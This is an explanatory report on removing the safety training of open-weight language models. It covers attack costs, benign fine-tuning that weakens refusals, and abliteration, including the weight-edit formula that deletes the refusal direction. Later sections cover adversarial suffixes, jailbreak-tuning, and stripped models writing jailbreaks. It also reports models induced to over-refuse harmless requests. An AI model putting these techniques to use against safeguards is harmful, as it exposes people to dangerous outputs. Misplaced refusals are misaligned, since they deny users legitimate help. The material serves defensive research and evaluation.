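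| July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Under $0.50, GPU only | 5 minutes | Standard methods and existing data; one GPU | Preprint, Volkov |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50, GPU only | 45 minutes | Same | Preprint, Volkov |
| February 2026 | Fifteen models, 7B to 20B | Not given | Not given | Expertise in reward training; one request | Preprint, Russinovich and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Six models, 8B to 30B | Not given | Under an hour for all six | Ready-made tool; one consumer machine | Vendor, Orr |
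| April 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (size not given) | Under $500, computing only | Not given | Research team | Second-hand report, Nexairi Mentis |
| May 2026 | Llama 3.3 (size not given) | Not given | Under 10 minutes | Ready-made tool; no specialist hardware | Journalism, The Irish Times |

### What safety training costs the developer

Developers don't publish itemised costs for safety training. The Financial Times article reports that AI companies have spent millions of dollars on guardrails, but gives no breakdown. Volkov notes that Meta hired hundreds of people to assess answers for its safety training. Even one million dollars would be 400,000 times the $2.50 he spent on GPU time to strip the safeguards from Llama 3 70B.

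The gap is even wider between stripping a model and building one. Volkov estimates that pretraining the 65-billion-weight Llama took more than 100 years of GPU time, compared with 45 minutes to strip a model of similar size. An attacker gets the pretrained model for free and pays only to change how it responds.

### What still costs real money

Running the largest open models is expensive, whether or not someone has stripped their safeguards. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Forkast, a news site, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and the download is about 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so the published version is already heavily compressed. Just holding it in memory would take twenty GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

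That would cost $60 an hour, or more than $1,400 a day, at about $3 an hour for each GPU, which is roughly the rate Volkov's figures imply. This is a rough estimate because it uses a 2024 price and leaves out the memory needed for the calculations themselves. An organised group could afford it, but most individuals could not for long. By contrast, a model with eight billion weights takes up about four gigabytes at four bits per weight, which many home computers can handle.

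Adding dangerous knowledge that a model lacks is a separate expense from removing its safeguards. When Russinovich and colleagues used GRP-Obliteration to train a safety-trained version of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 200 requests for sexual images, the share of harmful images it produced for such requests rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently. The researchers suggest that the generator had never properly learned some of those subjects and would need new examples to do so.

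The same would apply to a language model whose developer had kept dangerous material out of pretraining, as OpenAI did with hazardous biology for gpt-oss. An attacker would have to find accurate technical material, check it and train the model on it, which takes expertise as well as money. The prices in the table don't include this work. An attacker who could do it would need the model less. Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* excludes attackers who hold verified instructions because they already have what the defence is meant to deny them.

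## Ordinary training data that weakens refusals

A developer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, while fine-tuning it for an ordinary job. Qi and colleagues give the example of someone who turns a general model into a chatbot for high-school students and assumes the original safety training will keep working.

In a 2023 paper, researchers tested whether ordinary training data weakens refusals by fine-tuning models on three widely used datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a language model to answer questions about images. The researchers trained the models on each dataset for one pass and followed the official fine-tuning guidelines for Llama.

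| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to about 32% of the 330 test requests, up from about 5%. When the same model was trained on ten harmful examples instead, the rate was 88.8%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in models that process sound.

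Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among those that weakened most, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the pretraining text may have been uneven, but they didn't test either idea. A developer who looks only at the average could miss a large loss in one category.

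### Training settings

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size sets how many examples each step averages over. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the guidelines recommend, the harmfulness rate generally went up. They think larger, more erratic steps push the model further from its safety training. Extra passes over the data didn't necessarily raise the rate, probably because overfitting also made the model worse at answering harmful requests.

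Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss of safety often comes from poor training choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off. In their tests, better settings cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. They counted unsafe answers by matching keywords, which is a crude measure, but they used it for both figures.

### Why harmless data does damage

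Ordinary instruction datasets contain few refusals, and Qi and colleagues removed the safety-related examples from theirs. The thousands of examples that remain all show requests being fulfilled and none that the model should turn down, so training on them keeps raising the probability that a response opens by complying. Forgetting probably contributes too. The elasticity theory described earlier predicts that any further training will erode what the model learned from a small safety set faster than what it learned from the huge pretraining set.

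Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tried to separate the effect of new content from the effect of the training process. They had Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, answer the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harmfulness rose much less than after training on the original answers, and even fell after one pass over the Dolly questions. A model already gives its own answers high probabilities, so training on them changes the weights very little.

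Some harmless examples also do much more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, measured how closely the examples in Alpaca and Dolly resembled known harmful ones from the model's point of view. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests:

| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
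| Most similar to harmful examples | 71.0% | 53.3% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8% on the same test, so the closest Alpaca examples did about as much damage. Training on the least similar Alpaca examples gave only 3.8%.

The most damaging examples looked harmless to a human reader. Many were lists, bullet points or mathematical problems, and random samples of mathematical data did more harm than random samples of general instructions. One likely reason is that a list of steps for baking bread starts much like a list of steps for committing a crime. If safety training mostly changes how answers begin, training a model to start directly with a list could undo some of it. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

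### Is conflict between examples the cause?

*What is in Your Safe Data?* suggests that ordinary training data weakens refusals because of a minority of examples that push the model's weights in a direction that works against safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) goes further, arguing that the weight changes that improve performance on a task inherently conflict with those that preserve safety.

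In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that conflict is the main cause. After they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model answered 75.4% of Qi and colleagues' 330 requests unsafely, up from 6.2%. In a related comparison, the rate was 76.2% with random examples and 52.7% with the 100 examples that had the least conflict. Choosing low-conflict examples therefore reduced the damage, but most of it remained.

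Their figure for random examples is far higher than the 13.0% that He and colleagues found, although both teams used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The models, test requests and judges all differed, and the two papers don't show which difference matters most. The training in the newer experiment also damaged the model's general abilities, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. A developer who checked for that would probably have discarded the model.

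Guo and colleagues also studied refusals inside the model by converting each layer's intermediate output into scores for possible first words of the response. They compared words that begin a refusal with words that begin a compliant answer. In a safety-trained version of the model, the refusal words began to score higher in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. Fine-tuning seemed to leave the refusal signal in place but stop it from determining the response.

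They then copied activations from the safety-trained version into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing, but a high figure is expected there because those activations almost completely determine the first word. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it places the change late in the calculation.

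Another of their measurements concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. Let gᵢ be the gradient for the i-th harmful request, which describes how the log-probability of a refusal changes as the weights change. The sharpness of a block of weights is then

sharpness = max over v of (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢ · v)², where v has length 1

Sharpness is the average squared effect of the most disruptive small change to a given block of the model. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in part of the last layer was 11.2 times higher for refusals, but only 1.2 times higher for answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals depend on a narrow and fragile route to the output. However, the weakening of refusals may itself explain part of the increase, since gradients tend to be larger for answers to which the model now assigns low probability.

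*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar view by another method, suggesting that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. If that is right, repairing a model should take few resources, and Guo and colleagues' repair experiments, described below, support this.

### Where benign fine-tuning does little damage

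The large losses in *When Safety Routing Breaks* came from adjusting every weight. With LoRA the results were much better:

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

LoRA also preserved general ability. After training on 5,000 examples, Llama scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA and 28.0% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA's protection of refusals faded as the amount of training data grew, particularly for Llama, and it applies only to harmless data. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to strip the safeguards from Llama 2-Chat 70B.

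*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. The researchers chose tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions, because developers normally tune their settings to do well on a task. The models generally became more harmful during the first one or two passes over the data, then less harmful again. Both 8B models ended about where they started. Qwen3-4B, which started with a high harmfulness rate of 27.0%, often became safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B got worse on average.

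Fraser and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the later study, had also used LoRA and found that models fulfilled unsafe requests substantially more often in every case they tested. They tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, the model that also got worse in the later study. The later study mainly measured how often a separate program, Llama Guard, rated the answer harmful. Counting compliance, as Fraser and colleagues did, usually gives higher numbers because a model can fulfil a doubtful request with a harmless answer.

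### Unstable safety scores

Even with a single measure, the result of one test can mislead. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 versions of their models, repeating each training run five times and changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of the process. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 answers on their test of 440 requests. Testing the same finished model several times also gave different scores, because chat models normally pick their words partly at random. The spread was generally wider after fine-tuning.

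The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, the model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Their most striking scores were probably misleading. Qwen3-4B reached a harmfulness rate of 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but the training had also led it to answer harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of those letters as unsafe. The model had lost much of its ability to hold a conversation, and the ratings wrongly counted this as a loss of safety.

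### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca:

| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The best result removed less than half of the increase, and the rate stayed well above the original 5.5%. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples didn't help. Qi and colleagues expected an incomplete recovery, because OpenAI had originally trained the model with human feedback as well as sample answers. They didn't measure whether the added examples reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

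Adding the safety examples after fine-tuning may work better. Guo and colleagues found that ten were enough to reduce the rate of unsafe answers to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Different models or tests could explain why this result differs from the GPT-3.5 result, but it is also plausible that safety examples have more effect when the model isn't training at the same time on ordinary examples that weaken refusals.

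After this repair, most scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reading changed by less than four percentage points, often upwards, although one reading score fell by 10.6 points. Such benchmarks might not reveal that a model has become too quick to refuse, which is a real danger when the last stage of its training taught it to refuse. A developer should therefore also test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

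Extra safety training before fine-tuning was less reliable. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on another 256 safety examples, which reduced its rate of unsafe answers to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised the rate to 85.7%, higher than for the unmodified model. With about 10,000 extra safety examples, the rate after fine-tuning was 59.6%. A perfect safety score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model will stay safe afterward.

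### Safety-preserving versions of LoRA

Other methods limit how fine-tuning changes the model. SaLoRA tries to preserve the model's internal activations on safety-related prompts, and AsFT constrains each training step to a direction associated with safety. SafeLoRA corrects the weights after ordinary LoRA training. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model and treats the difference as the safety-related part of the weights. Where the LoRA change differs too much from this part, SafeLoRA keeps only the portion of the change that lies along the safety-related directions.

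Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA. The table shows task accuracy followed by harmfulness rate. The researchers tried several settings for each method, then picked the most accurate model for ordinary LoRA and for one version of SafeLoRA, and the safest model for the other version.

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
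| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.8%, 7.0% | 81.6%, 5.9% | 71.0%, 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

On mathematics, the method halved Llama's harmfulness while lowering its accuracy by less than a point, and it improved Qwen on both measures. On science, it reduced accuracy in every case, and the most accurate versions were more harmful than models trained with ordinary LoRA. These results fit Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the directions SafeLoRA relies on matter as much for useful learning as for safety. If so, discarding everything outside them will sometimes discard what the developer wanted the model to learn.

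This study has no comparable figure for SaLoRA. The SaLoRA and SafeLoRA papers used different harmful questions, judges and training settings, so their published results can't show which method loses less accuracy for the same safety.

### Re-testing after every fine-tune

None of these remedies is dependable, so developers need to test the finished model. Qi and colleagues recommend running every fine-tuned model on a broad set of harmful requests and not deploying any that fail. Testing takes time and computing power but doesn't reduce task performance, because it doesn't change the model.

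The newer measurements suggest that a developer checking whether fine-tuning has weakened refusals should also test the original model with the same requests and system prompt, report results by category, and repeat the test, ideally on several training runs. Using several sets of requests and several kinds of judge guards against the reversals that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw. They also recommend checking that the answers are coherent. Someone should read a sample of the answers, which would have exposed the one-letter replies at once.

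The same applies to models that other people have fine-tuned. Only some of the pages describing published models include safety notes, as the sample in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) shows.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a developer who releases an open-weight model could require such tests in its licence, though they acknowledge this would be hard to enforce. In 2023, they also doubted that US law made anyone clearly liable when a company accidentally weakens a model's safeguards and someone is harmed. The original developer could argue that the fine-tuning broke the link between its model and the harm.

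## Abliteration, the removal of the refusal direction

The methods described so far remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Abliteration needs no training, because it edits the weights with a direct calculation that removes the internal signal associated with refusing. The technique grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which found such a signal in all 13 of the open-weight chat models it studied. The models had 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and came from five families: Qwen, Yi (from the Chinese company 01.AI), Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

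### What the refusal direction is

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. Each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at any one point activations. An activation is a vector, so it has a direction, and many researchers think that models represent concepts as such directions.

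Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations for each set. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average and scaled the result to length 1 to get the refusal direction, r.

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. Suppose the average is (2, 1) for harmful requests and (1.4, 0.2) for harmless ones. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so r = (0.6, 0.8). To remove this direction from an activation h, calculate

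h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. For h = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6), which doesn't extend along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This operation is a projection.

The harmless average (1.4, 0.2) has a component of 1 along r, and removing it also leaves (0.8, −0.6). In this tiny model, the projection makes harmful and harmless requests identical. In a real model, activations differ in thousands of other ways, so the model can still represent what the request is about. The projection also moved the harmless activation, which is one source of side effects.

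### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues first removed the direction from the activations at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models had refused nearly all of these requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and a separate safety classifier rated many more of the responses unsafe.

Then they added the difference vector to the activations while the models answered 100 ordinary requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the toy example, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the harmless average (1.4, 0.2) gives (2, 1), the harmful average.

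The two tests complement each other, because removing a direction might stop refusals just by damaging the model, and adding one might cause refusals even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction to refuse.

A smaller experiment links the refusal direction to jailbreaks. An adversarial suffix is apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. On 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. With the suffix, the parts of the model that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment covered only one small model and one suffix, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks in general.

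### Why editing the weights makes the change permanent

Removing the direction from activations requires special software that intervenes every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights once has exactly the same effect. A layer adds its result to the residual stream by multiplying some input x by a matrix W. Replace W with

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

where rᵀW is the row of dot products between r and each column of W. The layer's new output is then W'x = Wx − r(r·Wx), which is the old output with the projection applied.

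Suppose W has the columns (2, 1) and (4, −3). The first becomes (0.8, −0.6), as above, and the second stays the same because it is already at right angles to r. For the input (1, 1), the old matrix gives (6, −2) and the new one gives (4.8, −3.6). Projecting (6, −2) directly gives the same result.

If someone edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream this way, no layer can add anything along r. The residual stream is the sum of what these matrices write, so it never has a component along r. The result is an ordinary model file that runs on standard software.

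The change to each matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so the edit is a rank-1 LoRA add-on that is calculated instead of trained. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. The method needs harmful requests but, unlike harmful fine-tuning, no harmful answers.

### How often the edited models complied

The researchers tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful.

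| Model | Original | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with it in place the edited models mostly still didn't give harmful answers. Anyone who runs their own copy can delete the system prompt, so the last column better shows what an attacker can get. But the middle column casts some doubt on the claim in the paper's title, because something in Llama 2 still stopped harmful answers after the edit had removed the direction. The wording of the system prompt didn't seem to explain this fully, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that the two model families may respond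 differently to system-level instructions.

The edit barely changed most scores for general ability. Arditi and colleagues published the work at the peer-reviewed conference NeurIPS 2024 and described it as an existence proof, since their method of finding the direction was probably not the best. They also didn't know what the direction represents, which could be refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal.

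### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated what the refusal direction represents. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token that follows it, just before the model's answer. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and mainly by whether the model was going to refuse at the second.

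Each point therefore gave its own direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction to harmless requests caused refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if it now rated the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

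This suggests that abliteration mostly removes the link between recognising harm and refusing. Harmful fine-tuning may do something similar. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples, the models began to comply with harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the request hardly changed. They propose using that signal as a built-in detector. It could help a provider that hosts the model, but someone running their own copy would have no reason to use it.

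However, some methods may weaken the recognition of harm as well. In the GRP-Obliteration experiments, training on a single request also made Gemma 3 12B rate requests as less harmful. The two studies used different models, and one measured activations while the other measured the model's written ratings.

### One direction or many?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but there could be others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for directions whose removal made a model answer harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones, without changing its ordinary answers.

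Wollschläger and colleagues found whole regions of such directions, called concept cones. A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. With two basic directions at right angles, for example, the cone is a quarter of a plane. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the researchers added dimensions. Among the Qwen models, this happened more slowly in the larger ones, which have longer lists of activations and so more room for separate directions.

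The directions in a cone could still all reflect one mechanism. The researchers found that removing one direction also weakened another at right angles to it in later layers, so directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent. They then set a stricter condition, that removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions in each model met this condition, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more also worked better than removing the direction found by averaging.

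An optimiser might find directions that stop refusals but that the model never uses. To check this, the researchers trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the new directions. The suffixes worked on 36% of harmful requests, about as often as removing the direction, so input text alone can suppress it. The researchers acknowledge that optimising all their directions towards the same sample answers may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

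### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions too vague to answer or tasks they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

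Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusals. One produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgements or reminders that the model isn't human.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing after removal of a direction computed from a single category or from all 11 together.

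| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single category (lowest to highest) | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0.0% to 14.1% |
| From all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core of refusal features, with extra features for particular subjects and styles. They also report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of the non-safety refusals remained. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the general safety direction reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals, although the two results come from different sets of test requests.

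*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar split within Gemma 2 9B. The refusal directions for harmful requests and for requests about the model itself were about 75° apart (a cosine of about 0.26). Removing either one mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

These findings weaken the 2024 paper's account of how models represent refusal much more than its account of how to switch refusal off. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), Young points out that even if refusal occupies many dimensions, an attacker may not have to remove them all.

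Russinovich writes in *Fool's Gold* that refusal in newer models is not a single direction. That may be true, but the experiments above used models released in 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about later models.

### Alice's test of five models

In a test that Orr ran for Alice in March 2026, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 5.8% (32 of 550 responses) to 98.0% (539 of 550) after abliteration. Orr put 110 requests to each of five models. A sixth model, Dolphin 3.0, served as a control because its makers had already fine-tuned it to drop its safety restrictions.

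| Model | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B (NVIDIA) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 4.5% | 99.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B (Mistral) | 10.0% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 10.9% | 96.4% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B (control) | 57.3% | 97.3% |

A model's initial refusal rate didn't predict the outcome. Nemotron refused every request before abliteration and none afterwards. Its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about three billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, gave it no protection. The control model still refused 43% of the requests despite its fine-tuning, and abliteration removed almost all of those refusals too.

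Orr also noticed that edited models often labelled a request as dangerous and then answered it anyway. Zhao and colleagues argue that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, which would explain this behaviour.

This is a vendor's own test. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers, and a manual audit followed. Orr counted partial answers as refusals, which makes the figures more conservative. But the models ran without a system prompt, gave only one answer per request, and had no more than 30 billion weights each. The test measured whether the models answered, not whether their answers were accurate.

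### Are newer models harder to abliterate?

The developer of ARA, a newer method for removing refusals, claims that removing a direction works well on older models but is increasingly inadequate on the latest ones. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. The fifth pair consisted of small Qwen models. Young edited each model with several methods that remove one or more directions. ARA adjusts the weights to make the model's internal outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, without looking for a direction.

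Young then put 972 harmful requests to each edited model and used an automatic judge to count the remaining refusals. After direction removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. With ARA, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. OLMo was the only pair in which the newer model's added resistance to direction removal clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. The newer Gemma model kept more refusals than its predecessor only on requests for malicious code, and the result reversed on the public test sets.

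So newer models were not consistently harder to strip. A test of a single model family, even one as clear-cut as Alice's, could have suggested that they were or that they weren't.

Differences between families may come partly from model design rather than safety training. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a normalisation step rescales each number in a layer's output by its own factor before adding the output to the residual stream. Suppose a layer's edited output is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r, and the step doubles only the second number. The result, (0.8, −1.2), has a component of −0.48 along r, so the step has reintroduced some of the direction that the edit removed. But this can't explain why the newer OLMo was more resistant than the older one, because both have the step.

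Young mentions other possible explanations. Later layers may partly compensate for an edit, and developers may have trained newer models in ways that make refusal harder to locate. The study tested neither explanation.

Every edit had the same limited search and the same cap on how far it could shift the model's answers to harmless requests. A more persistent attacker might therefore remove more refusals. Young ran ARA only once per model and didn't check the judge against human ratings, so the comparisons between methods are preliminary.

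## What a model can still do once its safeguards are gone

Most of the tests so far counted how often a stripped model answered harmful requests. The answers must also be correct to be useful, and removing a model's refusals can damage its other abilities. Four studies published between December 2025 and July 2026 measured that damage by comparing models before and after stripping.

### Willing answers can be wrong

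Researchers can't easily grade harmful answers, because checking them takes expertise and may be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics and biology. All eight jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

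Stronger models lose less capability when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues averaged results over 28 jailbreaks and found that a jailbroken model usually scored about as well as a non-jailbroken model one or two tiers below it. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with extended thinking still beat Anthropic's non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

Some of those jailbreaks make the model decode a cipher while it works on the problem. A stripped model gets the request in plain words and avoids that extra work, but it can still lack the ability to do what it agrees to do. In the 2026 comparison of older and newer models, Young cites a test in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

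### Jailbreak-tuning and abliteration compared

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, used two methods to remove the safeguards from six models, each with 4 to 14 billion weights. Three were ordinary chat models, and three were related models that reason step by step before answering.

One method was jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that include a jailbreak prompt, so that the model becomes susceptible to that prompt. Only 2% of Halloran's 5,000 training examples were harmful, and the rest were ordinary book text. The other method was weight orthogonalisation, the weight edit used in abliteration. The table shows results averaged over the six models.

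| Measure | Original | Jailbreak-tuned | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 74.0% | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 68.7% | 61.1% | 67.1% |
| Following instructions | 66.2% | 36.4% | 66.7% |
| Summaries with factual errors | 34.4% | 75.6% | 32.7% |
| Success at writing jailbreaks for other models | 56.4% | 53.4% | 67.1% |

Jailbreak-tuning and abliteration removed about the same share of refusals, and each worked better on three of the six models. But jailbreak-tuning lowered scores on seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following by 13.4% on average, compared with 2.2% for abliteration. Abliteration lowered scores by at most 0.6% for the three chat models and by 1.1% to 5.5% for the reasoning models.

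Halloran tested an ability that an attacker might want by having each model write jailbreaks against two other models. Abliteration raised the success rate in all twelve comparisons, and jailbreak-tuning lowered it in six.

A second test, with 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, is less informative. The original Llama 3.1 8B already scored 98.1% on it, even though it refused 98.4% of the harmful requests in the refusal test, so removing its safeguards could hardly raise its score. The test is also limited because a language model judged whether each answer would help, and nobody tried the attacks.

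### Why the two methods cost different amounts

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities that its training data doesn't exercise. Most of Halloran's examples were book passages, and the training went over them five times, which probably taught the models to continue text at the expense of following instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score fell from 79.9% to 30.9%.

These capability losses are due more to one recipe than to fine-tuning in general. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove the safeguards from Llama 2-Chat 70B and left its MMLU score almost unchanged.

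Abliteration changes the model much less than fine-tuning does, because it removes only the part of the model's activations that lies along the refusal direction. Activations on harmless requests usually have some component along that direction too, so the damage depends on how much the model uses it for other purposes.

The standard method limits this damage by testing many candidate directions and rejecting those that noticeably change the model's output on harmless requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* includes this check and found that abliteration preserved the quality of answers to harmless requests better than fine-tuning did.

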